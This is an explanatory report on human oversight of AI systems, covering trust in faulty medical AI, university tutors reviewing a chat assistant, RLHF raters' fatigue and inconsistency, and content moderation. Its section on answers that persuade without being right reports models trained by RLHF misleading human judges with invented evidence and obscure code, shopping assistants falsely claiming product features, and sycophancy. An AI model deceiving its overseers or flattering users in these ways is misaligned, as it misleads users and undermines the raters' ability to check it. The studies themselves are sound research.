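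Participants had some evidence available. The calculation below shows how often someone who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the AI if the two make mistakes independently.

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

When the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, participants see about two more disagreements in ten, which they could easily put down to chance. By the last block, the change should be easy to notice. But participants can't tell from a disagreement who is wrong, and having just read that the AI is 96% accurate, they have reason to doubt themselves. The group that answered first seems to have done so, since their confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though those answers stayed about as accurate. Average trust across both groups fell only from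 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants were still roughly neutral about the AI during a block in which every recommendation was wrong.

In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. This makes it unclear how much of the final result came from the wrong advice and how much from the confusing display. Real malfunctions may also be subtler, for instance affecting only one group of patients.

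Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, similarly found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. If so, an organisation cannot rely on experience alone to correct misplaced trust. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor the AI as well, because they can compare results across many patients while a doctor sees one at a time. If a hospital recorded doctors' unaided first answers, it could track the disagreement rate for the whole department. An increase from 2.6 to 4.4 disagreements in ten cases means little for one doctor on one morning, but over 1,000 cases it is an increase from about 260 to 440.

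A single session cannot show how trust develops over months of work. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and Everett's trial took an hour. Participants in the first stage of the fact-checking study took a median of 44 minutes and saw the correct answer after every statement, which few reviewers do. In the heart-sound experiment, an AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings. A clinician who has seen thousands of correct results might be slower to suspect a fault, or might know the system well enough to recognise one sooner.

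The effect of forcing could also wear off. People who will tolerate a 30-second delay for a quarter of an hour may start reading messages during it by the second week, and those who must answer first may enter whatever comes to mind because they know they can change it. But months of unaided first answers might preserve skills that reviewers would otherwise lose, and an hour-long experiment is too short to show that benefit. To find out, researchers have to leave an interface in place and watch how people use it once the novelty has gone, as Faas and colleagues did with the university tutors.

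## University tutors reviewing an AI learning assistant for three months

Faas and colleagues observed eight statistics tutors who taught weekly classes and marked homework at the researchers' university. The 159 students in their course had an AI chat assistant to help with weekly exercises, and the tutors had to comment on what the assistant should have done differently.

Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term, about 16 each. If every tutor reviewed the required five conversations a week for twelve weeks, and no two tutors picked the same conversation, they commented on 480, or about a fifth of the total.

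The lecturer wanted to find out how good the tutors' comments were and what effect they might have before letting them change the assistant. The comments led to one revision, in week 9, so for most of the term they changed nothing the students saw.

### Five qualities of good oversight work

Faas and colleagues assessed the tutors' work by five qualities from research on job design. Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, sorted 16 job characteristics into five groups whose initials spell SMART. The last column of the table applies the five groups to reviewers.

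| Quality | In any job | For a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks and skills, problems to solve | Cases differ, and some need real thought |
| Mastery | Feedback and a clear role | The reviewer knows what counts as a mistake and hears how they are doing |
| Autonomous | Freedom over decisions, methods and timing | The reviewer chooses which cases to check, and when |
| Relational | Support from colleagues, work that matters to others, contact with the people it helps | The reviewer can discuss cases and see whom the work affects |
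| Tolerable | Manageable demands that don't conflict with each other or with home life | There is enough time, and the reviewer's job is distinct from the AI's |

Parker and Knight surveyed 573 workers three times and found that each quality predicted later job satisfaction, directly or through intermediate steps such as finding the work meaningful. This is evidence about satisfaction in ordinary jobs, so it doesn't show that reviewers with more stimulating work catch more errors.

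Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had earlier applied the model to reviewers. They brought together 12 people with marking experience, half from computer science and half from psychology, in groups of three. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results, then realised they could not finish this way. They decided it would be better to check selected answers, such as those with no points or full points, or those of students who had narrowly failed.

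The choice of which answers to check also affected how participants felt. One felt bad because they checked answers that had received full points and so could only take points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and had a better experience.

The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Two left out the "accept" button for individual answers so that users would not feel they had to mark each one again. The designs also let users filter or group answers, and one had a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. The researchers combined participants' requests with the SMART model to produce twelve points for designers to consider. But a short workshop can't show how reviewers feel after weeks of the same work.

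### Twelve weeks with eight tutors

One researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings without joining the discussion. The tutors filled in four questionnaires, the first before they learned about the review task. After weeks 6 and 12 they attended one-hour workshops, where they wrote down their experiences and then worked in groups of four to sort them. The researchers used the first workshop to design six changes. The tutors worked with these from week 9, so they had only about three weeks to get used to them. None of the researchers helped to run the course, which probably made it easier for tutors to complain.

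Eight tutors are enough to reveal common problems but too few to estimate how common each one is. If three in ten similar tutors had a certain difficulty, a random sample of eight would have a 94% chance of including at least one who had it. Even if all eight shared a complaint, the share among similar tutors could be as low as 63%. The real uncertainty is larger, because these tutors were colleagues on a single course and one person's complaint in a group discussion may have prompted others.

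The study also had no comparison group, and the tutors received all the changes at about the same time. It therefore shows which changes tutors liked and how they used them, but not how much each one improved the work. The end of term may also have affected the later answers, since the tutors were students with their own courses.

### Boredom, doubt and disagreement

Six tutors complained about repetition in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. They had to read whole conversations, some very long, and repeat the same comments. The workload was manageable, but one tutor said it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Over the term, the tutors mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

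Some tutors enjoyed learning from the chats. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because reviewers who learn from the assistant may come to judge it by the assistant's own way of doing things. Baum and Laux raised the same worry about clinicians who adopt the way their software assesses risk.

The tutors' biggest concern in the first workshop was whether their comments had any effect. Seven tutors raised it then, and all eight raised it in the second workshop. Before week 9, they had good reason to doubt that their comments mattered. Most tutors also did not feel more capable with practice. Only one tutor's mastery rating rose between weeks 5 and 9, and some tutors' ratings fell.

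The tutors were also unsure what a good answer from the assistant looked like. A tutor might have to decide, for example, whether a hint helps a student think or gives too much away. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. In the first workshop, tutors mostly described such judgements as matters of opinion. By the second, they were asking for shared guidance so that they would all judge the assistant the same way.

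### The six changes

| Change | What it did | What it was meant to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select chats by features such as their length | Stimulation, autonomy, tolerability |
| Save for later | Let tutors mark a chat and return to it | Autonomy, tolerability |
| Feedback inbox | Showed tutors comments on their own comments | Mastery |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat, with a note, on a page that all tutors could see | Connection with colleagues |
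| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a misunderstanding or an AI mistake | Connection with students |
| Revised assistant | Gave students shorter background explanations and hints that revealed less | Stimulation, mastery |

The conversation filter was one of the two most popular changes. Seven tutors valued the control it gave them and used it to find the chats that interested them most. This made the work less monotonous, but if every tutor avoids dull chats, nobody will notice a fault that occurs mainly in those. A course could prevent this by letting tutors pick most of their chats and assigning the rest at random.

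Tutors had little need to save chats for later, because they could already decide when to work. One tutor found the feature useful for collecting difficult cases to discuss with teaching assistants or other tutors. Tutors liked getting comments in the feedback inbox but wanted them sooner and more often.

The tutors' other favourite feature was peer sharing, a new page where they posted chats they found interesting or funny. It gave the group what one tutor called "a sense of community". Tutors had been sharing anonymised chats through private channels before, so the page gave them something they already wanted.

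Messaging students did little to connect tutors with them, as the students remained anonymous and could not reply. Tutors valued it more as a way to respond to a particular mistake, whereas their ordinary comments applied to a whole chat. One tutor said it gave them more authority to judge where the assistant was going wrong, and another used the messages for comments meant for the assistant.

The researchers looked for recurring themes in the tutors' comments and rewrote the assistant's standing instructions based on them. Afterwards, tutors had a clearer sense that they were improving the assistant for future students. But one revision did not convince them that their later comments would matter, and they wanted the assistant to keep changing in response.

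The tutors preferred a few features they would use often. Faas and colleagues therefore propose extending the filter and peer sharing, updating the inbox and the assistant more frequently, and dropping the other two features.

### What the ratings measured

Mastery ratings rose for seven tutors after the redesign and stayed the same for the eighth. If ratings were equally likely to rise or fall, and the tutors answered independently, all seven would move in the same direction less than 2% of the time. The rise is therefore probably real, although the study cannot show which change caused it.

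The wording of the questionnaire may explain why mastery scores rose while every tutor still doubted the effect of the comments. The three mastery questions were about whether the task gave tutors information about their performance, whether they received feedback from the team, and whether they had clear goals. The inbox could have improved answers to the first two without making anyone believe that the assistant would change.

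Seven of the eight tutors rated the task as equally or less relational than before, even though they had praised peer sharing. The two questions behind this rating asked whether the work was likely to affect other people's lives significantly and whether it let tutors get to know others. Sharing chats with colleagues they already met every week would hardly change either answer. Faas and colleagues suggest that contact with colleagues may instead have made tutors more aware of how little contact they had with students.

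Ratings of stimulation became more varied, which suggests that the new interface helped some tutors more than others. Tolerability fell somewhat over the term. Autonomy was high from the start. The tutors also met students in class, so Faas and colleagues expect contact with other people to matter more to those who review AI as their main job.

### Can an interface supply the missing standard?

Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can determine what the assistant ought to do. An interface can display a standard, show tutors where they disagree, or help them discuss a case, but the teaching team or another responsible party has to choose the standard. If nobody does, whichever tutor opens the chat makes the choice. Without a standard, there is also no agreed list of errors to catch, so no one can calculate a tutor's hit rate.

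Someone still has to decide how to combine the tutors' comments. If three tutors want fuller hints and five want shorter ones, the course could follow the majority, ask the lecturer, or let students choose. Faas and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they decided which recurring themes to write into the assistant's instructions.

In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, people also monitor a system against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms, and can intervene based on their professional judgement as well. This approach is enough when professionals broadly agree, but the tutors did not.

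Reviewers in other projects have built shared standards for judging AI tutoring. For *EduFair-Bench* (2026), three people held four rounds of workshops on 180 replies by AI tutors, using their disagreements to refine written rules. They scored 0.93 for agreement on whether a reply gave away the answer, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This may overstate how well they would agree on new replies, because they developed the rules on the same 180. In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), two education graduate students discussed 20 sample answers and helped clarify the rules. They later scored 0.81 on a different measure of agreement.

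A written list of questions is not always enough to get reviewers to agree. *SPHERE* (2025) describes an evaluation in which about 60 teaching experts answered nine questions about each reply from an AI tutor, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.3). The projects used different questions and very different numbers of people, so we can't attribute the gap in agreement to the workshops alone. But discussing real cases seems likely to help, and an interface can support that, as peer sharing and saved chats already did to a small extent.

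Faas and colleagues are right that an interface cannot make the decision, but it could do more than display the result. The tutors might have agreed on most cases if they had spent a few hours comparing their judgements of the same chats. The lecturer would still have had to approve the standard they agreed on, because it could have been a poor one.

### Can an interface supply the missing effect?

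Faas and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the tutors' sense of impact. They argue that when reviewers' interventions do not reliably change the system or reach the people affected, the fault lies in how the organisation has set up oversight. This is persuasive because the tutors were right that their comments did very little, and a more encouraging interface would have misled them.

This conclusion separates the interface from the rest of the work too sharply. Student messaging added a button, but it also gave tutors a new way to contact students. The feedback inbox was useful only because someone read the tutors' comments and responded. If the course revised the assistant every two weeks, an interface could show tutors how the old and new versions answered the same question. Tutors would then see their effect on the assistant, though they still would not know whether students learned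 more.

Reviewers can see their effect much sooner if they check messages before students receive them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, in which 17 tutors supervised an AI that helped pupils aged 13 to 15 with mathematics. The tutors sent 74.4% of its 3,617 draft messages unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. The most common reason for an edit (44.3% of cases) was to adjust the pace of a conversation, often because a pupil was losing patience. The statistics tutors could not adjust the pace because their students had already left the chat.

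The British tutors also had a simpler standard, since they were told to revise each message until they would be satisfied to send it themselves. Each message went to one pupil, so two tutors could follow different teaching styles without conflict, but the statistics tutors' comments had to be merged into instructions for one assistant that served everyone.

All five British tutors the researchers interviewed valued being able to support more pupils at once, and three said they had picked up new teaching methods from the AI. The trial did not test whether seeing their effect made the tutors more satisfied. Google was also studying its own model. Because a tutor must be present for every message, the arrangement would be hard to offer to students who study at all hours.

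### Does better work lead to better checking?

Faas and colleagues measured how the tutors experienced the work, but not how accurately they did it. They did not plant errors in the chats or compare the tutors' comments with agreed answers, so it is unclear whether the tutors caught more or fewer of the assistant's mistakes after the redesign.

Other experiments suggest that people's experience of a task is an unreliable guide to their accuracy. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people online to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that its work would be discarded and gave another no information about the purpose of the work. The share of cells marked precisely was 7.2 percentage points lower in the first group, but the two groups rated the task about equally meaningful (3.44 and 3.54 out of 5).

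Reviewers can therefore become less accurate when their comments have no effect, even if a questionnaire doesn't detect the problem. Accuracy may fall less among the tutors, who only suspected that their comments were useless. The online workers had been told so outright, and may have concluded that nobody would check the quality of their work.

Accuracy can also improve while the experience gets worse. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone and chose how to rescue it from ten critical situations. For some of them, an AI left only one action to select. That action was correct in all nine situations that had a solution, but if the AI had been wrong, they could not have corrected it. They made better decisions than people with several options, but felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and the gap grew over the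 session.

Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate. This may be because people who understood the task felt more in control. Finding the task meaningful or enjoyable was not clearly related to accuracy. Better working conditions may still be worthwhile for the reviewers' sake, and may help an organisation keep them, but the organisation would have to measure accuracy separately.

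### The privacy of the students

To review the assistant, the tutors had to read what students had written to it. At the start of the course, students learned that tutors would read their chats to check the assistant's quality. They could opt out through a consent form when they first logged in or withdraw consent later. The interface showed no names, and the researchers did not publish any of the chats.

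Removing names offers limited protection in a course like this. The tutors also taught classes and marked exercises, so they might recognise a student from a particular mistake or way of writing. Students who worry about this may avoid asking the assistant basic questions, which would make it less useful to those who need it most. The study did not examine how students felt about the reviews.

Faas and colleagues point out that some changes that could improve the tutors' work would also expose students more. Messaging would let tutors contact individual students, and peer sharing would show a student's chat to the whole team. The earlier "Board of Shame" shows the risk, since what entertains reviewers may embarrass the student who wrote it. But tutors were already sharing chats privately, and a course can set rules for an official page more easily than for a private group.

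Tutors could instead review only the chats that students choose to share. This would give students more control and might give tutors the contact they wanted. But students are unlikely to share chats in which the assistant misled them without their noticing, and those chats most need a tutor's attention.

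## Paid raters whose judgements train AI models

Over a term, the university tutors' comments led to one revision of their assistant. Paid raters have more influence, because developers use their judgements as training data for chatbots and other AI models. If many raters habitually make the same mistake, the model can learn it and repeat it to every user.

### From one choice to a trained model

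A rater reads a prompt and two or more answers to it, applies the employer's guidelines, and picks the better answer or scores each one. Some tasks also ask for a written reason. Developers use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes in three stages. The developer first trains the AI on example answers. The developer then uses the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the AI so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

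The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a score 1.1 higher for A predicts that 75% of raters will choose A. Training starts from the choices raters made and finds scores that fit them.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with illustrative percentages, not data from real raters. Two answers are equally good, but one is more flattering. Rested raters choose each half the time. Tired raters, who supply a fifth of the ratings, choose the flattering answer 65% of the time. Overall, the flattering answer wins 53% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits this rate exactly scores it 0.12 higher.

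The last stage can enlarge the error. If λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the AI's behaviour, ideal training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 1, an AI that used to give each answer equally often would give the flattering one 53% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose it. With λ = 0.1, it would do so 77% of the time. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not help, because raters would still choose the flattering answer 53% of the time on average.

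### Rating screens and quality checks

In a typical task, the rater sees a conversation and two AI answers side by side, clicks on the better answer, and may be asked on a later page to explain the choice. Wu (2026) gave 50 people a task of this kind in *Aligning to Illusions*.

In other tasks, raters judge one answer at a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), raters checked single sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. They could search the web, and could label a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, or not in need of a source, or say that they couldn't judge it confidently. They completed about 25 ratings an hour.

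*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these chats can include sensitive personal information.

Companies and researchers use several checks on the ratings:

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Some items have an answer that experts have already settled. | Poor judgement on items without a settled answer |
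| Overlapping ratings | Several people rate the same item, and the majority decides. | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Hidden repeats | The same item returns later to the same rater. | A mistake the rater makes both times |
| Calibration tasks and audits | Raters judge common examples, and someone periodically re-examines past work. | Changes between audits |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the last of these for raters whose standards shift over time.

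Jain and colleagues collected about five or six ratings per sentence. Taking the majority raised accuracy only from 75.1% for individual raters to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The raters therefore seem to have made mistakes on many of the same sentences.

### Agreement and consistency

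Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Wu's participants agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic, 56.1% of the time. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their raters 63% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. If every pair had one better answer and all pairs were equally hard, 63% agreement would mean that each person found the better answer about three quarters of the time. But many pairs may have no better answer, so some of the disagreement could be a difference in taste.

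Wu also tested whether people remember what they chose. In a fifth of the trials, the page that asked for a reason secretly showed the answer the participant had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some defended the rejected answer. This suggests that a plausible written reason is weak evidence of a considered choice. It doesn't show that the original choices were poor, and a real rating system would not normally swap the answers.

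Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves. One rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

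Removing the most inconsistent raters from the second dataset changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the remaining raters judged prompts more harshly. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. The two groups may also have had different standards, so the new verdicts are not necessarily better.

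### Drift and fatigue

Direct measurements of fatigue come mostly from other kinds of labelling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed people who sorted images into ten categories, with 94.9% accuracy on average. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images, then became much less accurate. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed in a clear pattern, so the results show that drift happens but not how common it is.

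*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three raters as they labelled seven batches of texts by sentiment. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Two of the three raters had more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onward, when agreement between the raters also fell most steeply. This pattern would be expected if the raters had stopped thinking about each text, but longer runs can also occur when one sentiment becomes more common in the material.

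A change in a rater's standards can look like fatigue. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, including whether the wording was annoying. Each also labelled 80 hidden repeats, and they gave the same label as before to 61 and 67 of them. One of them called 5.6% of recent passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this person's threshold seems to have changed between days rather than because of fatigue.

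Preference ratings are harder to study this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the available datasets often include timestamps, but usually not time on task, breaks or workload. A company that kept rater identities with the timestamps could reconstruct each person's sessions, as researchers did for mammogram readers.

### Answers that persuade without being right

If raters reward answers that look correct, training may improve an answer's appearance more than its accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 people who judged answers to questions about long stories and ten students who judged computer programs. The participants had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

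Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely changed how often the AI was right, but people approved its work more often. For the questions about stories, the researchers trained the AI with two different reward models.

| Reward model | Hit rate before RLHF | Hit rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
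| Trained on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |

The share of faulty programs that people approved rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained AI defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to write.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that, for about 87% of questions, the AI could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the story at all. The AI therefore had little chance of raising its score by answering correctly, though it could still do so by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering,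 RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the settings and did not repeat the human part of the experiment.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends the setup as realistic because raters with little time cannot check long references either. Their own participants are an example, since the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. The experiment is still useful evidence about what can happen when neither the AI nor the judge has the facts, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

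*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar result in shopping assistants trained for users' immediate satisfaction. When the assistants had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, they claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When they had information that the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Tests of the models' internal probabilities suggested that they had not become much more confused about the facts. These were small models trained for a narrow goal, so commercial chatbots may not show an effect this large.

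*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for one form of the problem, an AI's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Training increases such agreement if agreeable answers are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. A developer could check for this before training.

### AI help for raters

One remedy is to show raters a critique written by another AI. OpenAI trained such a critic for code, called CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. But it sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a rater who would otherwise have been right. People working with the critic caught about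 as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help work for human raters who check facts. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority judgement was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving those raters search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

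Raters who saw only the evidence benefited when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the AI's conclusions began to reduce their accuracy. An employer that tests an aid on new raters would therefore have to test it again once they have more practice.

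*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of questions, including whether an AI was being deceptive. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people answered 28.4% correctly on their own and 38.3% when shown the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%, so the combination was hardly better. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically reliable.

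Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and sent people the parts the AI was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not improve the detection of deception. They suspect that the split separated the topics of a conversation without isolating the question of whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

Deferring to an AI's suggestions can make a rater more accurate, but it reduces the value of having a person rate the answer. If raters mostly copy the suggestions, the developer pays extra for the AI's own judgement and may mistake it for an independent check.

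### Could tired approvals train the next model?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on tired users' approvals could create a feedback loop, in which the AI learns to produce fluent explanations and simplified plans that make later overseers less careful. They describe this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. The evidence varies from step to step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People judge less carefully after long work. | Some labelling projects and Anthropic's test of permission prompts fit this, but there is little data on preference ratings. |
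| Careless judgements alter the reward model. | Wu showed this by deliberately swapping labels. |
| Training on a flawed reward makes answers more persuasive or less truthful. | Experiments with small models show that it can, under unusual conditions. |
| Those answers make the next reviewers less careful. | This is conjecture. |

The loop also depends on tired raters favouring a particular kind of answer. If a fifth of ratings were random clicks, an answer that careful raters preferred 75% of the time would still be chosen in 70% of comparisons, and the gap in scores would shrink from 1.10 to 0.85. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained raters may prefer immediate emotional validation, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

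Even random errors can do damage that a developer overlooks. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping about 16% of labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Errors on close pairs did much more harm than the same number on easy ones.

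Mitchell and colleagues cite related evidence from a 2026 study by Anthropic of real conversations with Claude. It found patterns in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, while the users rated those conversations favourably. This supports the concern that people can approve of conversations that don't benefit them. But these users rated their own conversations, whereas a paid rater usually judges a stranger's and follows guidelines. The study also doesn't show that fatigue caused the ratings or that Anthropic trained on them.

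Developers could interrupt the loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure of quality, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. For example, someone could recheck a random sample of approved work without a time limit.

### Pay, contracts and feedback

Advertised pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, found offers from $24 to $300 on different platforms for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. These figures cover all kinds of AI training work, not only rating. Better-paid workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human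 work* (2025), a news agency report published in Dawn, describes a much harsher part of the industry.

Workers may earn less than the advertised rate suggests. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, US data workers complain of unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks. For example, someone who is paid $45 an hour for 20 hours but spends another ten hours on unpaid training and waiting earns an average of $30 an hour.

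*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese feature by 科技迷M (2026), follows a former journalist identified by the pseudonym Katya. She joined Mercor, a company that sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. She had to install monitoring software. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. The project was paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it several days later.

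Mercor then offered Katya work rating chatbot conversations. The introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She had already lost one project without warning, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Raters who expect to lose work this way have a reason to keep going when they are tired.

Raters can also lack feedback on their performance. The US data workers complained of unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training. A company that knows the correct answers to some tasks could tell raters which of those they got wrong, as airports do after a planted test image. Katya could not have learned how her ratings affected the AI, because she did not know which AI it was.

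### How far AI feedback has replaced people

The share of training judgements that still comes from people is unclear. Mitchell and colleagues describe an economic shift towards AI feedback, in which a model does the rating. Ghafouri and colleagues consider human preferences still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. In programming, software can test whether code works, so developers need fewer human ratings of it. In experiments by Jain and Xu, AI raters outscored people overall.

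AI raters have weaknesses of their own. When Wu asked language models to compare two answers and then pressed them to reverse their choice, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials. Automated grading doesn't normally include such pressure, but the result suggests that an AI's verdict can depend on how someone asks for it.

Some of the work has moved from choosing between answers to writing the standards for judging them. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took hours. According to 科技迷M, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who define good work in fields where no automatic test exists. A developer can reuse a list of criteria to grade many answers without asking a person again. Each hour of an expert's work therefore covers more answers, but a mistake in one criterion affects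 every answer graded against it, while a mistaken choice between two answers affects only one comparison.

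## Content moderators working alongside AI

Content moderators decide what happens to posts on social media. Platforms can also use those decisions to train the classifiers that make most removals, so moderators, like paid raters, influence later AI systems. Since 2025, TikTok and Meta have cut moderators' jobs as AI takes over more of the work.

### Which posts reach a person

A classifier typically estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform removes the clearest violations automatically, leaves most other posts alone and sends some uncertain ones to a moderator. Moderators also handle posts that users report and appeals from users whose posts were removed.

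TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them without human review. People therefore reviewed about six million of the removed uploads.

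How other platforms divide the work is harder to tell. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' summary reports for the second half of 2025 with the records the platforms must file for individual moderation actions. Meta's summaries described extensive automation on Facebook and Instagram, but its individual records classed no action as fully automated. X recorded nearly all its actions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because those actions took place on the day the post appeared.

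Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators see pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse. Meta (2026) wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would train and evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. If Meta follows this plan, its remaining reviewers should see less graphic material but more cases that are hard to judge.

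Some reviewers now check automated decisions instead of deciding cases themselves. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), writing from inside Meta in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, report that automated systems decide nearly everything within their scope unless the law requires a person to decide. People now check samples of those decisions and estimate how many are right.

### The review screen and the working day

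A moderator works through a queue of posts, deciding whether each one breaks a rule and, if so, picking the rule from a menu with entries such as hate speech, self-injury or torture. Estimates range from about 700 to 2,000 posts a day. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves between 14 and 41 seconds for each post.

Employers also set accuracy targets. The journalist Casey Newton reported in 2019 that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix were expected to reach 95%. They had two 15-minute breaks, a half-hour lunch and nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to use when they felt overwhelmed.

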